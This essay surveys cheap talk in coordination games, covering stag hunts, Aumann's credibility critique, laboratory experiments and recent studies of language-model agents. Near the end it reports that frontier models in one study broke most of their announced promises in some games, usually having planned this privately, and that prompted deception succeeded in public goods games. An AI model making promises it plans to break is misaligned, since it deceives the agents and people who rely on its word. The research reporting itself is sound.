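# Cheap talk between language-model agents and the choice of efficient equilibria

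## The problem: several stable outcomes, one better for everyone

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and can't be verified by the listener. Saying "I'll be there at eight" is cheap talk, unlike signing a contract with a penalty clause. Such messages can help people coordinate. Several parties may all stand to gain from acting together but hold back because each is unsure what the others will do, and a few messages beforehand may be enough to get them to act. Economists have long tested this on people, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers also tested it on agents built on large language models, the text-generating AI systems that developers now often set to work in groups. How much cheap talk helps depends heavily on the game the players face.

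### Two hunters

The standard example goes back to Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first hunter's payoff and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
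|---|---|---|
| **First hunter hunts stag** | 10, 10 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunter hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 10 to 3, so both stay put. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0, so both stay put. If one hunts stag and the other hare, either would gain by switching to match the other, so those outcomes are unstable. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which nobody randomises, and both hunters prefer the one where they hunt stag.

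Economists call such equilibria Pareto-ranked, meaning that every player prefers a higher-ranked one to a lower-ranked one. The highest-ranked one is the efficient, or payoff-dominant, equilibrium. "Efficient" here refers only to the players' payoffs, so two firms that keep their prices high have also reached an efficient equilibrium, even though their customers pay more.

A hunter may still choose hare because of strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what the other player will do even when everyone knows all the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability the hunter assigns to the partner hunting stag. Stag then has an expected payoff of 10*p*, while hare yields 3 for certain, so stag is better only if *p* is above 0.3. A hunter who puts the chance at one in five does better to hunt hare. If the partner reasons the same way, both hunt hare and get 3. Each has made the best choice given their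 beliefs, and each was right that the other would probably hunt hare.

(At exactly 0.3 a hunter is indifferent, which gives a third equilibrium: both randomise and hunt stag three times in ten. It pays 3 on average, no better than hare, and any small shift in beliefs tips both hunters away from it.)

### When the safe choice pays 8

If the payoff for hare rises from 3 to 8 and nothing else changes, the same two outcomes are stable and both hunters still prefer the one where they both hunt stag. But the belief threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.8, so hunting stag is worth the risk only if a hunter is more than 80% sure that the partner will do the same.

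Game theorists also rank equilibria by risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does best against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Against such a partner, stag yields 5 on average, which is more than hare yields in the original game (3) but less than it yields in the altered game (8). The stag equilibrium is therefore efficient in both games but risk-dominant only in the original, while hare is risk-dominant in the altered game. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives the general condition. If a successful stag hunt has a payoff of 1 and the safe payoff is *x*, hare is risk-dominant whenever *x* exceeds one half.

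One could argue, in the spirit of Thomas Schelling's work on tacit bargaining, that players can coordinate on the stag without communicating because they know they would talk each other into it if they could speak. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming the collective rationality it is supposed to explain. As a counterexample, they offer a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90% sure that the stranger will accept, and they suspect that many people would hesitate even after a conversation.

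Stricter definitions of equilibrium also fail to single out one outcome. A player who deviates alone from either the stag or the hare equilibrium does strictly worse, and equilibria of that kind pass the usual tests for weeding out implausible ones. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance in 1988, ranked payoff dominance above it, though Harsanyi later changed his mind.

People's choices in the laboratory fit neither criterion well. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data on 970 subjects from eight earlier stag hunt experiments without communication. They then ran their own experiment, in which students played sixteen stag hunts in parallel for fifteen periods, with a new partner each period. Their preferred measure is the "basin of attraction" of stag, the highest probability of the partner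 hunting hare at which stag is still worth choosing. It equals one minus the belief threshold, so it is 0.7 when hare pays 3 and 0.2 when hare pays 8.

In the main version of the new experiment, the share choosing stag in the last period ranged from about 9% in the game with the smallest basin (0.09) to 97% in the game with the largest (0.77). The pattern was strong but had exceptions. In one game where stag was risk-dominant, the stag share rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. In the older data, some sessions reached 100% stag even though hare was risk-dominant. Students who played one game at a time also chose stag more often than those who faced the same game among sixteen.

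The game with hare at 8 has the same payoffs, after rescaling, as the first stag hunt experiment, which Russell Cooper and colleagues published in 1992. Without communication, their subjects overwhelmingly chose hare.

### Larger groups and the weakest link

Adding players makes the efficient outcome harder to reach. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, gave language models a four-player stag hunt with the same three payoffs: 10 each if all four hunt stag, 3 for anyone who hunts hare, and 0 for anyone who hunts stag when another player doesn't. The threshold of 0.3 applies here to the chance that *all three* others hunt stag. If each does so independently with probability *q*, stag is worth choosing only when *q*³ > 0.3, so *q* must be above about 0.67. If the payoff for hare were 8, *q* would have to be above about 0.93.

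Risk dominance also becomes ambiguous here. Competing theories of equilibrium selection agree for two players, but van Damme and Carlsson show that they generally disagree for more. In Harsanyi and Selten's version, each player starts with a forecast of the others' choices, which in this game gives each of them a 0.7 chance of hunting stag. With four players, the expected payoff from stag is 10 × 0.7³ = 3.43, slightly more than from hare. With five, it falls to 2.40, and the theory selects hare. A rival rule by Werner Güth does not depend on the number of players and selects stag in both cases.

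The weakest-link game, also called the minimum-effort game, extends the same problem. Each player chooses a level of effort and receives a reward that depends on the lowest effort in the group, minus a charge for their own effort. The group is like a production line that moves at the speed of its slowest worker. Experiments on the game began with *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990).

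Some invented numbers show how it works. Let effort run from 1 to 7, let each unit of a player's own effort cost 1, and let each unit of the group's minimum pay everyone 2:

payoff = 2 × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort)

If everyone chooses 7, each earns 7. If everyone chooses 1, each earns 1. Any common level is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who alone goes higher expends extra effort for no gain, and a player who alone goes lower saves 1 but loses 2 for each step down. The game therefore has seven equilibria, and everyone earns more at the higher ones. But a player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns −5.

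Suppose the others will each choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 beats choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, that partner must be more than 50% likely to choose 7. With nine partners acting independently, each must be more than about 93% likely to do so. Dal Bó and colleagues note that play in experiments of this type tends to settle quickly on the minimum effort.

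### Two games where talk has a different job

In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, two players can end up with a result that each likes less than another available one. The better result is stable in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a joint project in which each partner chooses high or low effort. If both choose high effort, each gets 7, and if both choose low effort, each gets 6. If their choices differ, the partner who chose low effort gets 8 and the other gets 5.

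Low effort pays 1 more whatever the partner does. Convincing the partner that you will work hard therefore achieves nothing, since a convinced partner still gains by slacking. In the stag hunt a hunter who becomes sure of the partner *wants* to hunt stag. The prisoner's dilemma has no belief that would make high effort the better choice. (That holds for the payoffs as written. Farrell and Rabin add that real people often play the game as if they wanted to cooperate with anyone who cooperates, which turns it back into something like a stag hunt.)

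In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. Each gets 2 if they are together at his or her favourite event, 1 if they are together at the other, and 0 if they are apart. Both joint outings are Nash equilibria, and neither is Pareto-better than the other. If the players randomise in equilibrium, each gets two thirds on average, less than the 1 from being together at the other's favourite event.

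*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) distinguishes two roles for messages. In the battle of the sexes, the players prefer different equilibria, so messages have to break the symmetry by settling who gets their preferred outcome. In the stag hunt, all players prefer the same equilibrium, and messages only have to reassure them that the others will choose it too.

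### What a free message can change

Cheap talk is free and non-binding, so a message does not change the payoffs. It can change what the listener believes the other player will do, and in a stag hunt that belief determines the listener's choice.

In the game with hare at 8, a hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare would choose hare. Suppose the partner then announces "stag", and that partners who intend to hunt stag always say so, while those who intend to hunt hare say "stag" a fraction *f* of the time. By Bayes' rule, the hunter's belief that the partner will hunt stag goes from 0.5 to 1/(1 + *f*). That belief rises to 1 if hare hunters never say "stag", reaches the threshold of 0.8 if a quarter of them do, and stays at 0.5 if all of them do. With hare at 3, a much less reliable announcement is enough. Even a hunter who starts at 0.2 should switch to stag as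 long as fewer than about 58% of hare hunters would say "stag". How many would do so depends on what they stand to gain by it, which is the subject of the theory of credible messages.

If listeners ignore all messages, a sender has no reason to prefer one message to another and may as well pick at random. And if messages are random, listeners are right to ignore them. This is called a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin, and also Crawford, stress that every game with cheap talk has one, so adding a channel for messages doesn't remove any of the original game's equilibria. After babbling, the hunters face the same stag hunt as before, and both hunting hare is still stable.

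Crawford explains that the usual tools for discarding implausible equilibria do not help here, because they work on payoffs and cheap-talk messages have no direct effect on payoffs. Farrell and Rabin therefore reject both the popular view that talk is worthless because it is cheap and the popular view that it reliably brings players to an efficient equilibrium. Theory allows for anything between the two, so much of the answer has to come from experiments.

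### How a language model plays

Language models play these games through text. In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, each model is given its player number, the rules and payoffs, the history of earlier rounds and the statement that its sole objective is to maximise its personal score. It replies in a fixed format with a passage of reasoning and a choice, "Hunt Stag" or "Hunt Hare", and a program reads and scores the choice.

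With communication, every round has two steps. Each model first gets a message prompt, which asks for a single word to broadcast to the group and states that the word is non-binding. It then gets an action prompt, which lists all four words and asks for an action. The message prompt also instructs the model to send something that will help it coordinate, and the action prompt suggests considering whether the others' words signal cooperation or a trick. Comparing rounds with and without communication therefore partly compares two sets of instructions.

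*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses the same four-player game. A round is one message step plus one action step, and a trial is a full game of five rounds with the same group. Within a trial, the models see every earlier message, action and payoff. Each new trial starts from a fresh prompt with an empty history, and there are 20 trials per condition. The paper reports how often individual models choose stag and how often all four do so in the same round. These rates can differ widely. If four agents each independently choose stag 90% of the time, all four choose it together only about 66% of the time.

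Sampling temperature is the other setting that matters. A language model assigns a score to each possible next piece of text, and an option with score *s* is chosen with probability proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. When *T* is near zero, the program almost always picks the top-scoring option. At higher values, it picks lower-scoring options more often. Madmoun and Lahlou used 0.7, and El Mir and colleagues used 0. At 0, repeated trials from the same prompt should come out nearly identical, so 20 of them are weaker evidence than trials with 20 pairs of human strangers. The first-round choices of El Mir and colleagues' models still varied a little between trials, presumably because of small numerical differences in how the hosted models run.

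Other studies vary the game, the models or the context. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open-weight models play repeated two-player games, including the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, each in six contexts. They tested whether messages make a model's behaviour steadier over time. Steadier behaviour is not necessarily more efficient, because a pair can consistently hunt hare even though both would do better hunting stag.

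These experiments differ from the usual ones with human subjects in ways that affect what the results mean. Crawford describes the typical laboratory design, in which experimenters pay subjects according to their payoffs, avoid labels with psychological associations, and keep re-matching people with anonymous partners so that nobody plays to influence later rounds. Dal Bó and colleagues called their two actions simply "1" and "2". The language models in the four-player games earn nothing and stay with the same group for the whole trial, and their instructions contain the words "Stag Hunt". Because the group stays together, hunting stag in round one can influence later rounds, so the 0.3 threshold, which applies to a game played once, is only a rough guide. The game's name is also a hint, since stag hunts are common in textbooks, and Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that a model's apparent reasoning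 may be pattern-matching on its training data.

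## When a statement of intent deserves belief

A hunter should trust a partner's announcement of "stag" less if many partners who intend to hunt hare would announce it too. Game theorists have argued since the late 1980s over how to predict this from the payoffs. In 1988 Joseph Farrell proposed that a listener should believe a promise if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. Robert Aumann objected in his 1990 paper *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* that a speaker who doesn't intend to keep a promise may want the listener to believe it just as much.

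### Farrell's test and Aumann's matrix

Farrell and Rabin illustrate the easy case with two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and have several restaurants to choose from. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Her message is self-committing, meaning that she has a reason to carry it out if Roberto believes it, since he will then go to Eatery 2. It is also self-signalling, meaning that she wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true. If she were going to Eatery 3, sending him to Eatery 2 would leave her eating alone. Farrell and Rabin regard a message with both properties as highly credible, whereas a promise to work hard in the prisoner's dilemma has neither property.

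In Aumann's example the promise is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin retell it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who each go after either stag or rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In this game, unlike the stag hunts described so far, two rabbit hunters compete, so each gets 7, while a hunter who has the rabbits to herself gets 8.

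Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so she keeps it. Now suppose Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits. She gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits, so she still wants Calliope to believe she will hunt stag. Artemis therefore says "stag" whatever she plans to do, and Calliope learns nothing from hearing it. If *p* is the probability that Artemis hunts stag, Calliope can expect 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting rabbits, so stag is better for her only when *p* is above 7/8. If Calliope was 60% sure before the message that Artemis would hunt stag, she is still 60% sure after it, and she hunts rabbits.

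Artemis would lie only if she doubted that Calliope would believe her, because a successful lie gets her 8 and keeping her word would have got her 9. *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) describes a sender who thinks the receiver will probably ignore the message and play safe, but might believe it. If Artemis thinks the chance of being believed is one half, she expects 4.5 from hunting stag and 7.5 from hunting rabbits, so she hunts rabbits. She would have expected only 7 if she had kept quiet, so she gains half a point from an announcement she doesn't mean.

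So whether Artemis keeps her word depends on how trusting she thinks Calliope is, and how trusting Calliope should be depends on what Artemis thinks. Mutual trust and mutual distrust are both consistent. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) likewise notes that the two theorists' views are each internally consistent, and that which one fits depends on beliefs.

Farrell already knew of the objection in 1988, and his answer depended on whether a player chooses her move or her message first. He found Aumann's criticism compelling if she chooses the move first. If she chooses the message first, he thought "matters are rather unclear", since she can still take its likely effect into account when she moves. Writing with Rabin in 1996, he granted that Aumann's argument had force but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the two hunters coordinate on the stag. Harsanyi found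 the argument more persuasive, and it changed his mind about payoff dominance.

Farrell and Rabin apply the same reasoning to price-fixing. One firm proposes to a rival that both cut output and go back to competing if either cheats. The proposal is self-committing as long as the firms care enough about future profits. But a firm that plans to cheat would also like its rival to accept, because it profits while the rival holds back. Aumann's logic implies that such an invitation conveys no information and is therefore harmless. Antitrust law still treats it as harmful, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence mostly supports the law.

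### The two conditions in symbols

Baliga and Morris express the two ideas as inequalities. Here *g*(*a*, *b*) is the sender's payoff when the sender does *a* and the receiver does *b*, and BR(*a*) is the receiver's best response to *a*.

- An action *a* is self-committing if *g*(*a*, BR(*a*)) > *g*(*a*′, BR(*a*)) for every other sender action *a*′.
- A game is self-signalling for the sender if *g*(*a*, BR(*a*)) > *g*(*a*, *b*) for every sender action *a* and every receiver action *b* other than BR(*a*).

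A promise is self-committing if the sender does best by keeping it once the receiver has responded to it. In Aumann's matrix, a sender who has promised to hunt stag then gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits, so the promise passes. Self-signalling compares what the sender gets from each of the receiver's possible actions, given what the sender will actually do. A sender who will hunt stag wants the receiver to hunt stag too (9 against 0). But a sender who will hunt rabbits also wants the receiver to hunt stag (8 against 7), so the promise is not self-signalling. The definition is strict because it covers every action the sender might take, not only the one announced.

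Many economic games fail this condition. A bank depositor wants the other depositors to leave their money in the bank, whether or not he is about to withdraw his own. Baliga and Morris call this a positive spillover, meaning that each player always prefers the others to choose the higher action. Such games fail the condition even though they often have an equilibrium that everyone likes best, which one might have expected to make talk work particularly well.

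### Senders who can't afford to keep the promise

Arguments about credibility in Aumann's game are hard to settle with ordinary equilibrium analysis, because babbling and trust can both be equilibria. Baliga and Morris get around this by making the untrustworthy sender a real possibility. Two firms each decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90 or 110 and brings in 100, but only if both firms invest. A firm also receives a spillover *x*, positive or negative, whenever the *other* firm invests. Firm 1's payoffs are:

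| Firm 1's cost and choice | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost 90, invests** | 10 + *x* | −90 |
| **Cost 90, doesn't invest** | *x* | 0 |
| **Cost 110, invests** | −10 + *x* | −110 |
| **Cost 110, doesn't invest** | *x* | 0 |

Everyone knows that firm 2's cost is 90. Firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only firm 1 knows which. A high-cost firm never invests. Firm 2's expected gain from investing is therefore at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10, so it stays out, and so does firm 1.

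Now let firm 1 send a message about its cost. Suppose *x* is −1, perhaps because a partner's new software causes a little trouble for a firm that keeps the old version. A high-cost firm 1 won't invest and would rather firm 2 didn't either, so it has no reason to hide its cost. Firm 2 can then trust the message "my cost is low", and both invest. If *x* is +1, a high-cost firm 1 still won't invest but would like firm 2 to do so, so it also claims a low cost. Firm 2 still puts the probability that firm 1 has a low cost at 4/5, short of the 9/10 it needs to invest, and neither firm invests in any equilibrium. Raising *x* from −1 to +1 therefore rules out joint investment, even though it makes joint investment worth more to each firm (11 instead of 9).

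The general result is that if the receiver has two actions and every type of sender wants it to take the same one, whatever the sender then does itself, messages carry no information in any equilibrium. If some message made the receiver more likely to take that action, every sender would send it. By contrast, Baliga and Morris show that a fully truthful equilibrium exists when the game is self-signalling and each type's equilibrium action is the one it would choose if it could commit in advance.

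This supports Aumann, but in a different game. The high-cost firm can never invest profitably, while Artemis would gladly hunt stag if she trusted Calliope. The impossibility result is also hard to extend. In one of Baliga and Morris's counterexamples, *x* is +1 and both firms talk, with costs of 10, 90 or 110. Firms with the lowest and highest costs send one message, and firms with the middle cost send a second, rarer one. The first message gives a better overall chance that the other firm invests (1/2 against 1/3), which is all that a high-cost firm cares about. The middle-cost firm gives up some of that chance because it can be certain that the other will invest when both send the second message. The messages are therefore informative even though every firm always wants the other to invest.

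Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, returns to games without private information and assumes that a listener who responds to messages at all takes them literally. Then a message that is self-committing in a self-signalling game guarantees coordination. In an investment game like Aumann's, every sender says "invest" once dominated strategies are ruled out, but the listener still can't tell what the sender will do, and every outcome remains possible. Lo's result is weaker than the claim that talk changes nothing, because talk could still help.

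### What people did in the laboratory

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton 1997, a working paper published as a journal article in 2001) reports an experiment that varied the payoff Aumann's argument depends on. At the University of Manchester, 160 people each played one of two games for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. In half of the sessions, both players first simultaneously completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer, and were told they did not have to stick to it. Game I is the stag hunt with hare at 8, with all payoffs multiplied by 100. Game II gives a safe player more when the partner takes the risk. Clark, Kay and Sefton later added Game III, where a safe player gets less when the partner takes the risk and so has a reason to be honest.

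| | Safe player's payoff if the partner plays safe | Safe player's payoff if the partner takes the risk | Belief needed to take the risk | Pairs in which both announced the risky action | Pairs that then both took it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game I** | 800 | 800 | 0.80 | 148 of 200 | 137 (93%) |
| **Game II** | 700 | 900 | 0.875 | 130 of 200 | 32 (25%) |
| **Game III** | 900 | 700 | 0.75 | 25 of 100 | 18 (72%) |

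In all three games two players who both take the risk get 1,000 each, and one who takes it alone gets nothing.

Messages raised the rate at which pairs reached the efficient outcome from 2% to 70% in Game I and from 5.5% to 18.5% in Game II. People announced the risky action about equally often in the two games (86% and 81%), so the difference came from what they did after the announcements. In Game I, most of the players who announced the risky action and then played safe had just seen their partner announce the safe one, compared with only about a quarter in Game II. Given how others behaved, the most profitable policy in Game II was to announce the risky action and play safe, as Aumann's argument implies. Messages also increased mismatches in Game II from 27% to 47% of outcomes.

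Game II also requires more confidence than Game I, 0.875 instead of 0.8, but this probably explains little of the gap. Play without messages was nearly the same in the two games, and Charness later varied the belief threshold over a wider range with almost no effect.

Charness ran sessions in Barcelona with 252 people, who played in groups of six for ten periods and changed partners at random. Only one player in each pair sent a message, by marking A or B on a slip of paper that read "I intend to play". Two players who both took the risky action got 90 each, two who played safe got 70 each, and a safe player whose partner took the risk got 80. The three versions of the game differed in what a player who took the risk alone received: 50, 10 or 0. The last is Aumann's matrix multiplied by ten. The belief thresholds are 2/3, 6/7 and 7/8. (Charness gives 5/6 for the middle one, but the payoffs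 imply 6/7.)

Pairs reached the efficient outcome 86% of the time with messages and 16% without them. The rates with messages were 84%, 88% and 86% in the three versions. Senders announced the risky action 95% of the time. After those announcements, senders followed through 94% of the time, and receivers took the risk equally often. The senders' follow-through rate was above all three thresholds, so receivers were right to trust the message.

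Reluctance to break a written promise doesn't fully explain the players' behavior. In a prisoner's dilemma run the same way, 79% of senders announced that they would cooperate, but about 10% of those senders did, and receivers mostly ignored the announcement.

Charness also counted what safe players announced, which is the behaviour Aumann's argument concerns. In the three Aumann-type games, 19 of the 30 senders who played safe had announced the risky action. Charness repeated the experiment with the payoffs of Clark and colleagues' Game I, where a safe player gains nothing from the partner's risk, and 20 of the 23 senders who played safe announced it. With the payoffs of Game II, all 13 safe senders announced the risky action. Senders do seem to lie when they gain from it, as Aumann supposed, but very few senders in these sessions played safe. Without messages, 35% of choices were risky.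 With messages, 91% were, and the share was only slightly higher, at 94%, among senders who announced the risky action. The content of the message therefore added little information. Most of the effect came from having a message stage, after which senders expected to be trusted and acted on that expectation.

That fits Farrell's point about timing, which Charness also tested. In six further groups, senders had to write down their action before they marked their message, and everyone knew this. In the version with a threshold of 6/7, pairs reached the efficient outcome 38% of the time, compared with 88% when the message came first and 13% without messages. Senders still announced the risky action 82% of the time, but they had chosen it in only 57% of those cases. Two groups took the risky action almost always, two soon gave it up almost entirely, and two were still mixed after ten periods.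 With so few groups, the result is rough. By the most cautious test, it differs significantly from the result when the message came first, but not from the result without messages.

Standard theory gives no reason for the order of message and action to matter. In either order the receiver sees the message but not the action, so the strategic situation is the same. In *Timing of Messages and the Aumann Conjecture*, Zultan points out that the usual models can't account for the effect because they leave out timing, and proposes a model that splits the sender into more than one self.

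The two experiments produced very different results in Aumann's own case. In Manchester, people with Game II payoffs reached the efficient outcome 18.5% of the time. When Charness used the same payoffs in Barcelona, people there reached it 84% of the time. Charness suggests the difference may come from the number of speakers, the use of paper instead of computer messages, or different expectations among the students. Recent results give some support to the first explanation. In *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov 2024), people recruited online played a stag hunt in which both players gained equally from the efficient equilibrium. They reached it in 90% of late rounds with one sender and 51% with two.

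The data refute the claim that a message like Artemis's cannot affect play, because messages made risky choices more common even in Game II. But the data do support a weaker version of Aumann's argument, that agreements are fragile when a player who plays safe gains from the partner's trust.

Credible messages are not enough either, because somebody has to propose the efficient outcome. In Game III, where nobody had a reason to lie, only about half of the messages announced the risky action, and play settled on the safe equilibrium. Clark and colleagues suspect that people saw too little reason to risk a certain 900 for 1,000. In another of Agranov's games, only one of the two players stood to gain from the efficient equilibrium. With one sender, fewer than half of the messages proposed that equilibrium, compared with 92% in the equal version, and pairs reached it 27% of the time.

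### The games that language models have played

The same two conditions can be applied to the payoffs in games given to language models. In the four-player stag hunt of El Mir and colleagues, a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do. It neither gains nor loses by saying "stag", so the payoffs give it no reason to be honest. The game is not strictly self-signalling, because the definition requires the sender to prefer the right response and this player is indifferent. Still, it is Game I with more players and a much lower safe payoff, and in Charness's rerun of Game I nearly all players who chose the safe action told the truth. A model that wanted to outscore the others would have a motive to lie, since misled stag hunters get 0, but the instructions mention only its own score.

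If language models keep their promises in this game, that says little about Aumann's objection, which doesn't apply to it.

It does apply to the two-player stag hunt of Lorè and colleagues. If both players take the risk, they get 5 each, and if both play safe, they get 1 each. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. A model that intends to play safe would like its partner to take the risk, since that triples its own payoff. But if *p* is the probability that the partner takes the risk, the expected payoff is 5*p* from taking the risk and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from playing safe. Taking the risk is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/3, and the efficient equilibrium is also risk-dominant. A listener who starts with *p* at 50% should take the risk even if the message is worthless. Charness cites theoretical work by Andreas Blume in which one-way talk can be reliably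 effective when the speaker's preferred equilibrium is not risk-dominated, a condition this game meets.

Repeated play also weakens the incentive to lie. In Lorè and colleagues' experiment, pairs of models play ten rounds without knowing when the game will end. A model that misleads its partner gains 2 once, but if the partner plays safe from then on, both earn 4 less in every later round than if they took the risk together.

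Researchers have also given language models a weakest-link game in which each player's payoff is three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. A player who plans an effort of 3 gets 3 × 3 − 2 × 3 = 3 whether everyone else chooses 3 or 7. It benefits when the others match its effort but gains nothing more if they exceed it, so it has nothing to gain from an inflated announcement that the others believe. If it expects them to choose a bit less than it announces, though, it has a reason to exaggerate a little.

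Other games used with language models fail even Farrell's test. In a fishing game from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), three agents share a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total. Each may take up to five. An agent that announces it will take none and then takes five does better than one that keeps its word, as long as the others hold back. The prisoner's dilemma that Lorè and colleagues used has the same problem.

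| Game | Would a player keep the promise if the others believed it? | What does a player who plans to break it gain if the others believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Four-player stag hunt, 10/3/0** | Yes | Nothing (3 either way) |
| **Weakest link, 3 × minimum − 2 × own effort** | Yes | Nothing from effort above its own |
| **Two-player stag hunt, 5/3/1/0** | Yes | 3 instead of 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, 5/3/1/0** | No | 5 instead of 1 |
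| **Fishing from a shared lake** | No | A larger catch, if the lake survives |

It is hard to find an experiment that repeats the Manchester comparison with language models, changing only what a safe player gains from a trusting partner. The nearest experiments compare whole games. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models played six repeated games, and the same model could be perfectly honest in one and break nearly all of its announcements in another. That suggests that incentives matter a great deal, but the games differ in more than the incentive to lie. The procedure may matter too, because each model states a private plan before its public announcement, which resembles the order in which Charness's senders became less reliable. In the conditions with the most deception, when a model broke an announcement, it had already planned to do so in over 90%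 of cases.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) also compares games, using agents prompted to be honest or deceptive. Deception worked poorly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a partner can stop cooperating with a liar, but worked well in a public goods game, where nobody can exclude the liar from the benefits.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) varies the conflict of interest by degrees, but for messages about facts rather than promises about actions. In its benchmark, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to act as if it were higher by an amount *b*. In theory, a sender with a *b* of 0.01 can credibly report which of seven intervals the number lies in, while one with a *b* of 0.12 can report only which of two. A similar experiment on promises would gradually raise the payoff a safe player gets when its partner is trusting,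 starting from the 3 in the four-player stag hunt. It would record how often models that hunt hare had first announced "stag".

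## Why shared language and a preference for honesty matter

Credible messages don't remove the babbling equilibrium. Even in the stag hunt with a hare payoff of 8, where a hunter gains nothing by lying, both hunters may ignore each other's messages and hunt hare. Theorists therefore have to assume more than rational players and credible messages to predict that talk will lead to the efficient equilibrium.

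### The secret handshake

One approach is to ask which strategies would survive in a large population whose members meet in random pairs and copy whatever works. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, when almost everyone plays it, a small group playing any other strategy would do worse than the rest.

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, showed how newcomers can break up an inefficient convention. Take Aumann's game from the previous section, in which two stag hunters get 9 each and two rabbit hunters get 7 each. Suppose everyone hunts rabbits and nobody whistles. A few newcomers then start to whistle before each hunt. They hunt stag with anyone who also whistles and rabbits with anyone who doesn't. If newcomers make up a share *ε* of the population, an established hunter gets 7 in every hunt, while a newcomer averages

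7(1 − *ε*) + 9*ε* = 7 + 2*ε*

Newcomers do better even when there are few of them, so others copy them. Robson called the signal a secret handshake. The whistle needs no prior meaning, and cheating doesn't undermine it in this game because someone who whistles and then hunts rabbits gets 8 from a newcomer, less than the 9 from joining in.

Robson's newcomers arrive as a group, but Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, reach a similar result when only one player at a time can change strategy. In their example, two players get 2 each if both choose GOOD, 1 each if both choose BAD, and nothing if their choices differ. At the start, everyone says the same word and plays BAD.

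1. Nobody says the unusual word, so a player loses nothing by deciding to answer it with GOOD. One by one, all the players may drift into that habit without ever having to act on it.
2. Once they have, a player who says the unusual word and plays GOOD gets 2 instead of 1, and others follow.
3. Once everyone gets 2, any change of strategy that lowered a player's payoff would be a loss, and players in the model never accept a loss.

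Kim and Sobel prove that this works in every two-player game where one pair of payoffs is better for both players than any other. Two messages are enough, and payoffs reach the efficient level with probability one. Aumann's game meets the condition, as do the other stag hunts described so far, so it doesn't matter here whether a promise is self-signalling. The result also extends to larger groups if everyone hears every message.

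The proof gives no time limit, though, and Kim and Sobel suspect that convergence could be slow. Their route to efficiency requires players in one role to change strategy one after another while players in the other role keep theirs. The prediction also no longer holds when interests conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma, the population keeps moving between outcomes that favour one side, outcomes that favour the other, and mutual defection.

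### When every word is taken

A handshake works only if the established players don't already use it. *Language, Meaning, and Games* (Heller, 2014) gives an example where they use every message. Two players each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They get 3 each if both choose *a*, 2 each if both choose *b*, 1 each if both choose *c*, and nothing if their choices differ. Each player first sends one of four messages at random, then plays *c* if the two messages match and *b* if they don't. Messages match a quarter of the time, so players average 1.75 when they could get 3.

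Newcomers who want to play *a* together can't recognise each other, because established players also send every message they might choose. Suppose newcomers play *a* whenever both sides have sent the first message. Nearly everyone they meet is an established player, who plays *c* in that case, so the newcomers usually get 0 instead of 1. Sending one message more often doesn't help either, because newcomers' messages then match each other more often, and matching messages lead to the worst of the three equilibria.

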